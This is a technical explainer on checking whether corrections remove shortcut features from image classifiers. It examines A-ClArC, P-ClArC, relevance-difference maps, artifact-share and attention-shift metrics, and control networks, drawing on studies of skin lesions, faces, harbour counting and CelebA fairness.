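Inserting one unit of the CAV raises the horse logit by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If fine-tuning shifts the weights along the CAV until this effect disappears, they become −1.44 and 1.08. The network then passes the accuracy test, since inserting the CAV changes the logit by 0.6 × (−1.44) + 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. But a real watermark still raises the logit by 1.08, more than a third of its original effect. If the CAV had been at right angles to the correct direction, the watermark would have kept its full effect of 3, and the network would still have passed the test.

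This is why Anders and colleagues used relevance differences as a second check. They can compute the maps on real photographs that already contain the artifact, without using the CAV. With the useless CAV in the example, the watermark's relevance stays at 3 and the difference map shows no change there, which contradicts the accuracy test and exposes the mistake.

The partly wrong CAV is harder to detect. The watermark's relevance falls from 3 to 1.08, so the difference map shows a clear loss in the right place. This map and the accuracy test both suggest that the correction worked, but the network still relies on the watermark. Only the corrected network's own map shows the remaining relevance of 1.08.

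The two checks can also disagree in the other direction, when relevance on the artifact decreases but accuracy on artifact-inserted images remains poor. The correction may have been too weak to change the predictions, or it may have worked on the few images the researchers looked at but not on most others. Using both checks is therefore more informative than using either alone.

Anders and colleagues report that the correction failed for the class "ocarina", a small wind instrument. When a correction in a hidden layer fails, the cause may be the CAV or the fine-tuning. Running LRP from the score of the CAV's own classifier, as described earlier, can help to tell which. If that map highlights the instrument or the background instead of the artifact, the CAV was wrong before fine-tuning began. If it highlights the artifact, the CAV may still be imperfect, but weak or badly placed fine-tuning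 becomes a more likely explanation.

### How much weight the ImageNet maps can bear

The maps provide much weaker evidence than the accuracy results. Anders and colleagues show difference maps for a few example images and judge them by eye. Readers can see that a watermark turned red in these examples, but not how often this happens across a class. Judging by eye also favours the expected answer, because someone who knows where the watermark is will look there first and may miss equally large changes elsewhere.

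The control network only partly solves this problem. It shows whether ordinary fine-tuning produces a similar red patch in the same image. But one control network isn't enough to measure how much such networks vary, and a difference between one training run of each kind may be partly due to chance.

The researchers used attribution maps to find the artifacts and then to judge the corrections. Both steps, and the accuracy test, would miss an artifact that the maps do not show.

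Delzer and Bender later ran a broader comparison of related corrections, using small datasets in which an unwanted feature almost always accompanied one class. They included the projection variant and a newer method that penalises a network's sensitivity to the CAV during training, but not A-ClArC itself. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the network's prediction.

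Before any maps can be compared, fitting a CAV requires labels showing which images contain the unwanted feature. Delzer and Bender found that labelling by hand is often infeasible, and that labels were hard to obtain with SpRAy when the features were complex or when very few images broke the usual pairing of feature and class. Wrong labels could produce a misdirected CAV of the sort that makes the accuracy test circular, so the check on real photographs is most important when the artifact is hardest to identify.

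## Do the maps look different when the feature is only blocked?

A-ClArC corrects a network by training it further. Anders and colleagues also tested projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which leaves the learned weights unchanged and inserts a fixed filter after one layer. The resulting relevance differences can look like those from fine-tuning, with red on the artifact and smaller changes elsewhere. However, the researchers count P-ClArC as suppression rather than unlearning.

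### A filter instead of training

The filter replaces the activations $x$ of the chosen layer with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

Here $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average of the activations for images without the artifact. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, while $vv^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $v$. The first term therefore deletes the image's own component along $v$, and the second puts the average component of artifact-free images in its place. Because $v \cdot v = 1$, the activation along $v$ becomes

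$$v \cdot h(x) = v \cdot x - v \cdot x + v \cdot z = v \cdot z$$

This value is the same for every image, so the later layers can no longer use it to detect the watermark. Everything at right angles to $v$ passes through unchanged. The hidden-layer version of A-ClArC uses the same formula, but its $z$ is the average for images that do contain the artifact.

P-ClArC depends on what Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption, that the network encodes everything else at right angles to $v$. If that holds, artifact-free images all have about the same activation along $v$, so the filter hardly affects them.

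### Why blocking and fine-tuning can give the same map

In the two-input network, the watermark has its own hidden unit, so the CAV is (0, 1). That unit is at 0 for pictures without a watermark, and the filter holds it at 0 for all pictures. For a watermarked horse, the filter lowers the logit from 4 to 1. In the map, the watermark's relevance falls from 3 to 0 and the object's stays at 1. A network fine-tuned until its readout weights are 1 and 0 produces the same logit and map as the filtered network for every picture.

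The match extends beyond this example. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, Anders and colleagues show that the filter has the same effect as adjusting the classifier's constant and changing its weights to

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

An engineer could therefore merge the filter into a linear readout directly after it. This would change the readout's weights and remove the added operation, but the outputs would be identical. The formula also matches fine-tuning for the slightly wrong CAV in the previous section, (0.6, 0.8). Both change the weights from 0 and 3 to −1.44 and 1.08.

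A reader therefore cannot tell from a relevance difference alone whether the engineers removed the feature or only blocked it, and would have to inspect the network itself for a filter.

A gain in relevance on the object also doesn't show that the network has learned to use the object more, because the filter alone can produce one. Suppose the CAV is (−0.6, 0.8), perhaps because the horses in the watermarked examples were less prominent. With original weights of 1 and 3, the filter produces effective weights of 2.08 and 1.56, so the object's contribution more than doubles without any training. Anders and colleagues saw such a gain in the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", where the artifact was the wearer's bare upper body. With the filter at layer 10 of VGG-16, the upper body lost relevance and the trunks gained some.

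### Scores with the artifact inserted

To measure the filter's effect, Anders and colleagues inserted the CAV into the activations of all test images and compared the scores with and without the filter. They tested the ImageNet network and two others of the same design. One classified skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 dataset, in which colourful band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles). If that network relied on the band-aids, it could classify a cancer as benign. The other classified faces from the Adience dataset as male or female, and its artifact was shirt collars.

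| Network and layer | Class scored | Unedited images | CAV inserted | CAV inserted, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, layer 4 | True class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, layer 4 | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions, layer 0 | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Skin lesions, layer 0 | "Melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions, layer 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
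| Skin lesions, layer 10 | "Melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Faces, layer 10 | "Male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The ImageNet scores are averages of logits, each divided by the largest absolute logit for the same image. The other scores are average probabilities. The skin-lesion scores come mostly from the network's training images, because the public test set has no labels.

The recovery in the last column is weak evidence because the filter removes the same CAV that the researchers inserted, which is the circularity described earlier. For example, inserting the CAV at layer 0 of the skin-lesion network lowered the score for moles to zero, so the direction could hardly represent a feature that the network used as evidence of a mole. The filter still raised the true class from 0.38 to 0.83.

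The column before it is more informative about the CAV. Inserting the CAV at layer 10 raised the mole score from 0.51 to 0.94, as expected of a band-aid direction. But any other feature typical of moles would also raise the score, so Anders and colleagues needed a way to see what the CAV had captured.

### Maps of the CAV's own classifier

They used the CAV maps described earlier, in which LRP starts from the CAV classifier's score, $v \cdot x + b$, instead of a class logit. Each activation $x_i$ receives a relevance of $v_i x_i$, which LRP passes back to the pixels as usual. The layers after the CAV do not affect this map, so it shows what the CAV detects but not whether any class logit depends on it.

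Coloured digits provided a test with a known answer. A blue digit is dark in the red and green channels, where a white digit is bright, and most of the map's relevance fell on those two channels. When Anders and colleagues replaced the CAV with random directions, the filter lowered accuracy far below that of the uncorrected network, so removing an arbitrary direction does not explain the benefit of the real CAVs.

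On ImageNet, the best layer depended on the artifact. Many laptop pictures show the same digitally drawn lid from the same angle. The CAV map traced the lid's outline at layer 4 but marked only the corners at layer 10. For the mannequin heads in the class "stole", the layer 4 map highlighted both the head and the stole, while the layer 10 map highlighted almost only the head. The relevance differences were usually cleanest at the layer where the CAV maps were cleanest.

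Some of this agreement follows from the method. If the later layers were linear with weights $w$, the filter would change the weight of activation $i$ by $-(w \cdot v)v_i$ and its relevance by

$$\Delta R_i = -(w \cdot v)\, v_i x_i$$

This is the CAV classifier's relevance multiplied by one number. The earlier layers pass both back to the pixels in the same proportions, so if the later layers were linear, the difference map would be a rescaled copy of the CAV map with the signs reversed. The two would look alike if red marked a loss in the difference map and support in the CAV map. The difference map would add only how strongly, if at all, the class logit had depended on the CAV direction. VGG-16's later layers are not linear, so its two maps can look different.

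The maps did disagree for the rounded corners of some "stole" photographs. The CAV map marked the corners at both layers. With the filter at layer 4, the corners lost relevance as intended. At layer 10, most of the loss fell on the blue stole, and the corners gained relevance. Besides the scaling problem mentioned earlier, Anders and colleagues point out that every photograph with rounded corners shows the same person in the same blue stole, so no choice of examples could separate the two features. The CAV probably encoded both, and the filter removed the corners at the earlier layer and the stole at the later one. The filter can therefore reduce relevance in the wrong place even when the CAV map looks right.

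### Skin lesions and faces

The skin-lesion maps come close to an ideal result. At layer 10, the CAV map marked the band-aids precisely and showed the mole as neutral or even as evidence against a band-aid. In the difference maps, the band-aids lost a lot of relevance and the moles gained some. Anders and colleagues conclude that the filter shifted the network's focus to the moles. The blue on the moles could also have a less favorable explanation, because a CAV with a negative component for moles would increase their relevance, just as (−0.6, 0.8) did for the horse. At layer 4, the CAV map was more diffuse, and the filter often took relevance from the mole as well. These observations come from three images.

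For the faces, the researchers fitted the CAV to hand-picked images of men with and without collars, because few women in the dataset wear one. The filter overshot, lowering the average probability of "male" to 0.40, well below the original 0.51. Either the network had relied heavily on collars, or the CAV also contained other features that are common in the images of men. The maps support the second possibility, since uncovered ears lost relevance along with the collars.

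The same filter was unreliable in images of women. The CAV classifier located their collars less precisely, and in one image the collar's relevance rose while that of the eyes and hairline fell. In another, the classifier seems to have detected the outline of long hair as a collar. A difference map from a photograph of a man would have suggested a fairly successful correction, but it could not show how the filter would act on a photograph of a woman.

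At layer 10, the filter corrected 8.4 percent of the misclassified men and 3.1 percent of the misclassified women, but it introduced errors for 0.4 percent of the correctly classified men and 0.9 percent of the correctly classified women. The new errors outnumbered the corrections because the network had already been right about 94 percent of the time. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because collars also help predict the label in the test images.

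### Harm to valid features

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) used ISIC 2019 and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, to test the assumption that artifact-free images hardly vary along the CAV. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor by adding a green box to a third of the training images from one class of bird and relabeling those images as a second class.

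The assumption failed on both datasets. In ResNet-18, another standard image classifier, birds of the second class had high activations along the green-box direction even without a box. The network had encoded the box together with features of the class the box predicted. In the skin images, the artifact was a bright reflection, and clean pictures with pale skin or white patches also scored high along its direction. Deleting such a direction removes information the network may need.

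The CAVs could also be poor. Bareeva and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, to compare each CAV with how the activations changed when they added the artifact to an image. With ordinary dataset examples, the weight vector of a linear classifier scored only 0.04 for the green box and 0.33 for the reflection. A classifier's weights only have to separate two sets of images, and the direction that does this best can differ from the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. CAVs based on the covariance between the activations and the artifact labels scored higher, at 0.56 and 0.47. With pairs of images that differed only in the artifact, these scores rose to 0.82 and 0.62, and the researchers used the resulting CAVs for their corrections.

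They then measured the artifact share, the percentage of a map's relevance that falls inside the artifact's region, before and after applying P-ClArC. EfficientNet-B0 is a third image classifier.

| Network and dataset | Artifact share (%) | Accuracy with artifact (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, birds | 28.6 → 17.9 | 12.1 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 40.1 |
| VGG-16, birds | 22.7 → 11.8 | 27.3 → 0.0 | 98.8 → 59.9 |
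| EfficientNet-B0, birds | 37.0 → 24.8 | 6.1 → 3.0 | 99.4 → 91.6 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 23.9 → 19.0 | 50.1 → 45.1 | 83.3 → 61.0 |
| VGG-16, skin lesions | 46.3 → 21.1 | 20.1 → 56.8 | 79.5 → 63.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 22.2 → 19.4 | 57.9 → 51.7 | 85.3 → 51.5 |

For the skin lesions, the first two columns of figures come from a test set with a reflection added to every image, and the last column comes from clean images in the ordinary test set.

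The artifact share fell in all six cases, but accuracy on images with the artifact improved in only two. One of those improvements is misleading, because ResNet-18 reached 100 percent on birds with the green box only after the filter pushed images towards those birds' original class, including many clean birds from the other class. VGG-16's artifact share on the birds fell by half, but it then misclassified every image with a box.

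In the proposed remedy, reactive correction, the network first classifies the image without the filter. If it predicts a class linked to the artifact, or if a separate detector finds the artifact, the later layers run again with the filter on. This also helps when one class's artifact is another's valid feature. For example, striped hurdles shouldn't count as evidence for a horse, but a network needs stripes to recognise a zebra.

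With the artifact detector, ResNet-18 correctly classified 97.6 percent of clean birds and 97.0 percent of birds with the box. Its artifact share was 18.0 percent, compared with 17.9 percent under the permanent filter, which had reduced accuracy on clean birds to 40.1 percent. The share therefore barely distinguished a correction that worked from one that ruined accuracy on clean birds. In VGG-16, the artifact share fell from 22.7 to 11.3 percent when the filter acted only on birds predicted to belong to the second class, yet accuracy stayed at 98.8 percent on clean birds and 27.3 percent on birds with the box, the same as in the uncorrected network.

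With reactive correction, the conditions sometimes fail to switch the filter on. VGG-16's artifact share on the altered skin images was 38.7 percent when the filter required both the class and the detector to match, and 21.1 percent when the filter was permanent. Bareeva and colleagues add that the filter can still damage valid features in images that contain the artifact, and that blocking a single direction may not eliminate the artifact's relevance.

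### P-ClArC against other corrections

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC with four other corrections when examples were scarce. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions, for a total of nine settings. In the eight settings they constructed, the unwanted feature was so closely tied to a class that each rare combination of class and feature appeared in only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. In one dataset, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one.

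They judged the corrections by average group accuracy, not by relevance maps. This score is the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and unwanted feature, so a network cannot do well by getting only the common combinations right.

Their version of P-ClArC also trained the layers after the filter for up to 100 epochs, so the results reflect blocking combined with reweighting. In the original setting, the artifact occurred in only one class, so the network had already learned to classify images without it. When the unwanted feature separates the two classes almost perfectly, the network may have learned little else, in which case blocking the feature leaves the later layers almost nothing to use.

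Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds slightly altered training images, ranked first in six of the nine settings. The method that penalises sensitivity to the CAV came second overall. P-ClArC rarely came first or second, but it was the only one of these three explanation-based methods to improve the score in every setting. Its gains varied widely. On simple coloured squares, where background brightness was the unwanted feature, it raised the score from 51.1 to 78.6 percent, while counterfactual distillation reached 94.5 percent. On the watermarked faces in the same kind of split, P-ClArC raised the score from 51.3 to 65.9 percent. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the unwanted feature was the person's gender, it gained less than two points in either version.

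The ranking changed on one version of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the hospital's typical colouring correlated with the diagnosis. Counterfactual distillation left the score at 75.4 percent, and the penalty method lowered it slightly. P-ClArC raised it to 81.5 percent, just below the 81.8 percent from retraining the last layer on a balanced set.

The comparison was harder for some methods than for others. Counterfactual distillation used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert to check the altered images. In eight of the settings, only 32 images were available for retraining the last layer. The small validation sets also made it hard to choose a good layer or CAV. On one version of the squares, the penalty method scored 79.6 percent with correct labels for the unwanted feature but 86.8 percent with less accurate labels from SpRAy. Delzer and Bender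 attribute such reversals mainly to choosing each method's settings with two validation images per rare combination.

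## How is the change in relevance turned into a number?

Bareeva and colleagues reported a single number, the artifact share, computed from the relevance maps of each network they corrected. Researchers can average such a number over thousands of images instead of judging a few red patches by eye. But every measure of this kind discards most of the map, so whether a correction looks successful can depend on which part the measure keeps.

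### Artifact share and heatmap coverage

If $M$ is the artifact's region, the artifact share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}$$

Calculating this number requires a mask that marks the artifact in each image. Researchers who paste in a watermark already know where it is, but someone has to outline natural artifacts.

Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, average the same fraction over $N$ images and call it heatmap coverage:

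$$HC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\text{sum}(H_j \odot M_j)}{\text{sum}(H_j)}$$

Here $H_j$ is the map for image $j$, and the mask $M_j$ is 1 inside the marked boxes and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Both measures detect relevance moving between the region and the rest of the image. Because they are ratios, they share the weaknesses of normalised maps described earlier. They don't change when relevance falls by the same proportion across the whole map, and they fall when only the object gains relevance.

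A region's share of the relevance can also rise while its absolute relevance falls. *Forget and Explain* (Ahsan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It compares four ways of making a network forget a random 5 percent of the nodes. With one of them, GraphEditor, the forgotten nodes' share of the attribution on the Pubmed dataset rose from 4.23 to 5.03 percent in one of the two architectures. Ahsan and colleagues explain such increases as a ratio effect, in which pruning neighbouring nodes concentrates attribution on the forgotten nodes even though absolute scores fall.

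The starting values in that experiment also show why a region's share of the relevance needs to be compared with its size. The nodes to be forgotten made up 5 percent of the graph and held about 5 percent of the attribution, so their attribution per node was only about average at the start. A watermark that held 5 percent of the relevance on 0.5 percent of the pixels would have ten times the average relevance per pixel.

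Negative relevance can also push a feature's share of the total above 100 percent. If a watermark has a relevance of 3, a horse 2 and a fence −4, the total is 1 and the watermark's share is 300 percent. Counting only positive relevance keeps the share from exceeding 100 percent, but it leaves out evidence against the class.

### Attention shift has no direction

Pujol Vidal and colleagues' second measure, attention shift, uses the difference between two maps:

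$$AS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{std}\big(H_j^{\text{mod}} - H_j^{\text{orig}}\big)$$

The standard deviation, std, over all pixels of the difference map measures how unevenly the scores changed. Reversing the sign of every change leaves it the same, so moving relevance onto an artifact gives the same value as the reverse shift off it.

Suppose a map has only four parts, a watermark, a horse, the sky and some grass, and each starts with a relevance of 2.

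| What changes | New map (watermark, horse, sky, grass) | Watermark's share | Attention shift | Watermark's relevance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark loses 2 to the horse | 0, 4, 2, 2 | 0% | 1.41 | −2 |
| Horse loses 2 to the watermark | 4, 0, 2, 2 | 50% | 1.41 | +2 |
| Sky loses 2 to the grass | 2, 2, 0, 4 | 25% | 1.41 | 0 |
| Watermark loses 2, nothing else changes | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 0% | 0.87 | −2 |
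| Every score halves | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 0 | −1 |

The watermark loses all its relevance in the fourth row, yet the attention shift is smaller than when only the background changes. Attention shift measures roughly how much two maps differ, but it is computed without a mask, so it doesn't show where the change happened.

The standard deviation is also insensitive to changes in small regions. If a fraction $q$ of the pixels changes by $d$ and the rest stay the same, the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For a region covering 0.4 percent of the image, this is only $0.06d$. Random changes a sixteenth as large, spread over the whole image, would produce about the same standard deviation.

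Ahsan and colleagues' heatmap shift is the mean absolute change in relevance per node, so it doesn't show whether relevance rose or fell either. They also compute this mean over the forgotten nodes alone, which shows how much those nodes changed but still doesn't separate gains from losses.

### Teaching a network to stop counting people

Pujol Vidal and colleagues tested their measures on a network that counts objects in thermal images of a harbour front. The original network gave one total for people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. They imagined a regulator using the EU's data protection law to object to counting people, so the network had to learn to count only the other three.

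They relabelled the images with totals that left out the people, who remained visible in the pictures. They then trained a reference network from random weights on the new labels for 10 epochs, as long as the original network had trained on the old ones.

Four other networks started as copies of the original and were trained on the new labels for 3 epochs. The first received only this fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the others, the researchers pruned the 95 percent of weights smallest in magnitude in the second network and reset the same weights to new starting values in the third. In the fourth, called Confuse, they added random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers.

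The maps came from SIDU (similarity difference and uniqueness), which builds image masks from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each mask by how much its feature affects the output and how distinctive that feature is, then combines the masks into a heatmap. The scores rank areas by importance but do not divide the output among the pixels as LRP does, so a coverage of 0.4 percent does not mean that people account for 0.4 percent of the count.

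| Network | Mean counting error | Coverage of people (×10⁻³) | Coverage of other objects (×10⁻³) | People's coverage ÷ others' | Attention shift (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 3.98 | 3.90 | 1.02 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 2.80 | 6.83 | 0.41 | 1.43 |
| Pruned | 0.61 | 2.51 | 6.43 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| Reset | 0.57 | 2.21 | 5.46 | 0.41 | 1.49 |
| Confuse | 0.59 | 1.99 | 7.63 | 0.26 | 1.49 |
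| Retrained | 0.55 | 1.22 | 3.30 | 0.37 | 2.09 |

The counting errors are the clearest evidence that the corrections worked. The original network's error of 2.04 probably comes mostly from people it still counted who were not included in the new labels. All four modified networks had errors close to the retrained network's 0.55.

Coverage of people fell by 30 percent after fine-tuning, by half with Confuse and by 69 percent with retraining. The two measures rank the networks differently. Pruning left less coverage on people than fine-tuning did, but its attention shift was slightly smaller.

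### Do traces of people remain?

Pujol Vidal and colleagues note that attention shifted less in every modified network than in the retrained network, and infer that some attention to people remains. They conclude that the maps reveal traces of the pattern the networks were meant to unlearn.

Attention shift cannot support this inference. The four modified networks started from the original network's weights, but the retrained network started from random ones. Its maps would therefore probably have differed more from the original's regardless of what it had learned to count. Training a second network from new random weights on the old labels, which include people, would show how much of the shift comes from the different starting weights alone.

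The coverage of people is better evidence because it at least concerns the right part of the image. The fine-tuned network's coverage of people was more than twice the retrained network's (2.80 against 1.22), but its coverage of the other objects was also about twice as high. The fifth column of the table divides the coverage of people by the coverage of other objects, which removes most of the gap. By this ratio, Confuse did better than retraining. The retrained network's coverage of people was low partly because its maps gave less importance to labelled objects of every kind.

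Shorter training could also explain the modified networks' coverage of people. They trained for 3 epochs against 10, and Pujol Vidal and colleagues attribute their slightly higher counting errors to this difference. Training them for longer would show whether the coverage keeps falling or settles above the retrained network's level. Only settling above that level would support the idea of a lasting trace.

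The coverage values are also so small that they are hard to tell from chance. The camera's images are 288 by 384 pixels, or 110,592 in total, according to Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues in *Seasons in Drift*. A map that spread its scores evenly over the image would match the original network's coverage of 3.98 × 10⁻³ if people's boxes filled about 440 of those pixels. The dataset's web page, ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*, lists about 5.5 person boxes per frame, so each box would need to fill only about 80 pixels. This is plausible, since 97 percent of the person boxes are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, according to Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023) in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*.

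Johansen and colleagues count 550,696 vehicle boxes larger than 96 by 96 pixels in about 1.07 million frames. Unless they overlap heavily, these boxes alone would fill about 4 percent of the average image. Yet none of the networks' maps had as much as 0.8 percent of their total relevance on the objects that were supposed to be counted. If the published box sizes are right and the test images are typical, the maps gave vehicles less relevance than they would have received if it were spread evenly over the image. In that case, small differences in the coverage of people are weak evidence of what the networks had learned about people.

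Two features of the set-up make the measure even less precise. SIDU maps, like Grad-CAM maps, are too coarse to separate a person a few pixels wide from the surroundings. A cyclist's box also overlaps the bicycle's, so the map for a network that correctly counts bicycles will show some importance inside people's boxes.

### Retraining from scratch as a reference point

Retraining is the usual standard for unlearning because the aim is a network that behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating unlearning in image models, defines its scores as distances from a retrained network, with zero as the best result. Some scores compare the two networks' outputs, and one compares their weights. A distance between weights is hard to interpret because two networks trained from different random starts can behave alike but have very different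 weights.

The reference network needs to be one that had no reason to learn the feature. For a watermark, this means retraining on images without it, because a network retrained on the old images would probably learn the same shortcut again. The harbour network's new labels removed the reason to count people, but it may still have needed to recognise them to avoid mistaking them for something it should count. It is therefore a sensible reference for checking whether a network has stopped counting people, but a poor one for checking whether it has stopped encoding them. Pujol Vidal and colleagues describe its example heatmap as giving significant attention to areas with people.

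The starting weights matter too. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applied a restoration test to 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and recovered much of the supposedly unlearned information after most of them. The same was true even after retraining from a pretrained network, because the pretrained weights already contained the features. The harbour reference avoids this problem by starting from random weights.

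The modified harbour networks may well have retained traces of people. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) found that a forgotten class was substantially easier to recover after three forms of approximate unlearning than after exact retraining, even though the unlearning had succeeded at the output. That evidence came from the networks' internal representations, which Pujol Vidal and colleagues did not test.

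A retrained network can also score perfectly for a trivial reason. On every dataset in Ahsan and colleagues' study, the forgotten nodes' share of attribution fell to exactly 0 percent after retraining, because those nodes were no longer in the graph.

Researchers can compare the modified network's maps directly with the retrained network's. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps by eye, for only three examples. On a picture of a bird from the data to be forgotten, the unlearned and retrained networks both predict "cat", which the paper takes as a sign of proper forgetting. In another example, the original network identified a car with a confidence of 0.998 although its map showed only weak activation, so a faint map does not always mean an uncertain prediction.

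### Neckties, smiles and fairness

A measure of relevance is more convincing if it changes along with something researchers can measure independently, such as fairness. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) examined whether networks treat groups more equally when relevance moves away from a protected attribute, a characteristic that should not affect the decision.

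They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise smiles. The protected attribute was a necktie in one task and a hat in another. They left out some photographs to set the correlation between the attribute and smiling at values from 0 to 0.8. The corrections used separate images with the same correlation, and the test images had no correlation between the two.

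The researchers drew a rectangle around the usual position of the tie and computed its share of the relevance. They also used three measures that compare the original and modified networks inside the rectangle $M$. The first is the average difference:

$$ADR = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \big(R_p^{\text{orig}} - R_p^{\text{mod}}\big)$$

A positive value means relevance fell, which is the opposite of the sign convention used for relevance differences here. The second measure is the fraction of pixels in the rectangle whose relevance fell. The third is a statistical test of whether the rectangle's mean relevance fell across the images, which returns 1 if the result is significant at the 1 percent level and 0 otherwise.

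Unlike attention shift, all three measures show whether relevance rose or fell, and where. The fraction of pixels doesn't account for the size of each change, and it would be near one half if the changes were purely random. The test shows whether a fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 10,000 images it would return 1 for an average fall of only 0.03 standard deviations.

Negative relevance can reverse the meaning of all three formulas. In the maps of smiling people with ties, the tie area had strongly negative relevance, so it counted as evidence against a smile in the original network. If a correction moves every pixel there from −2 to 0, the average difference is −2 and no pixel has decreased. The formulas would score this complete success as a failure. Taking absolute values first would avoid this.

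For fairness, Sztukiewicz and colleagues used equalized odds, based on the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) of people with and without the attribute:

$$EO = \max\big(|TPR_1 - TPR_0|,\ |FPR_1 - FPR_0|\big)$$

If a network recognises 90 percent of smiles on people with ties and 70 percent on people without, its EO is at least 0.2, where zero is the fairest score.

All the networks became less fair as the correlation increased, but most corrections improved on the original network. One of the two adversarial methods, which fine-tune the network against a second network that detects bias, scored best. It also did well on the relevance measures, although the averaged LRP maps showed only a modest reduction in relevance around the tie.

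Two methods designed to remove artifacts changed the maps most. A-ClArC lowered the relevance of the tie area in all four combinations of tie and smile. RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to the CAV, almost eliminated it in every group except people with ties who were not smiling, where the original network's use of the tie area had been most noticeable. Both methods improved fairness, although neither trains the network for it, and reduced accuracy.

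Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and relevance are linked in both directions, and report the same conclusions for hats and for maps made with integrated gradients. Their results support a looser connection. One of their methods adjusts only the score at which the network's answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". This can make error rates more equal, but it left every map unchanged because it did not change the network. Among the other methods, the fairest did not produce the clearest change in the maps.

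The evidence for the link therefore comes from a few methods, all of which trained the network further, and the study reports no correlation between the two kinds of score. Its charts include a network that received only ordinary fine-tuning, but the text does not compare the corrected networks with it. Some of the change around the tie may have come from the extra training alone.

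## How much would the maps have changed anyway?

Any extra training can change relevance maps, even if it isn't meant to remove a feature. Researchers need to know how much the maps change under such training before they can attribute a difference to the correction.

### What the control network accounts for

In their ImageNet experiments, Anders and colleagues allowed for this movement with a control network, fine-tuned without the correction. Suppose a watermark has a relevance of 3.0 in the original network, 2.4 in the control network and 1.0 in the modified network. Subtracting the control's relevance difference from the modified network's gives

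$$(1.0 - 3.0) - (2.4 - 3.0) = 1.0 - 2.4 = -1.4$$

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 0.6 of the total fall of 2.0, and the correction accounted for the other 1.4. If the original value had been 5.0, the difference map would have shown a fall of 4.0, but the correction would still account for only 1.4.

The watermark's relevance can also rise in the control network, because that network keeps training on images in which the watermark predicts the label. If the relevance had risen to 3.5 there, the correction would account for a fall of 2.5, more than the visible fall of 2.0.

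The cancellation works only for plain subtraction. In the earlier example of a map with four parts, moving relevance from the watermark to the horse and moving it from the sky to the grass each gave an attention shift of 1.41. If the correction did the first and ordinary fine-tuning did the second, subtracting one attention shift from the other would give zero, as if the correction had no effect. The attention shift computed directly between the modified network's map and the control's is 2.

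The control should match the modified network in everything but the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a design to measure how harmful training data changes a model's answers. It compares versions of a model fine-tuned on increasing shares of harmful content with one fine-tuned only on correct advice, keeping the size of the training set and the amount of training fixed. This design would also suit artifacts. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the watermark, researchers could insert it into 0, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the pictures in the other classes, with 0 as the control. If the watermark's relevance fell at each step, chance would be a less likely explanation than it is for one low value.

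In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) ask for placebo controls, which separate the effect of an intervention from general drift during training. For a watermark, the placebo could be an irrelevant symbol pasted into the same number of pictures. An ordinary control network never trains on edited pictures, so it cannot show whether the editing itself changed the maps.

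### Chest X-rays before and after unfreezing

Ordinary fine-tuning can change maps a lot. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) took three networks pretrained on ImageNet (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for ten epochs, then unfroze the earlier layers and trained for ten more. They compared maps from epoch 8 with maps from epoch 19.

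Nobody was trying to remove a feature, so these changes give a rough idea of how much a control network's maps might change. These changes may be larger than usual because the earlier layers were adapting to X-rays for the first time.

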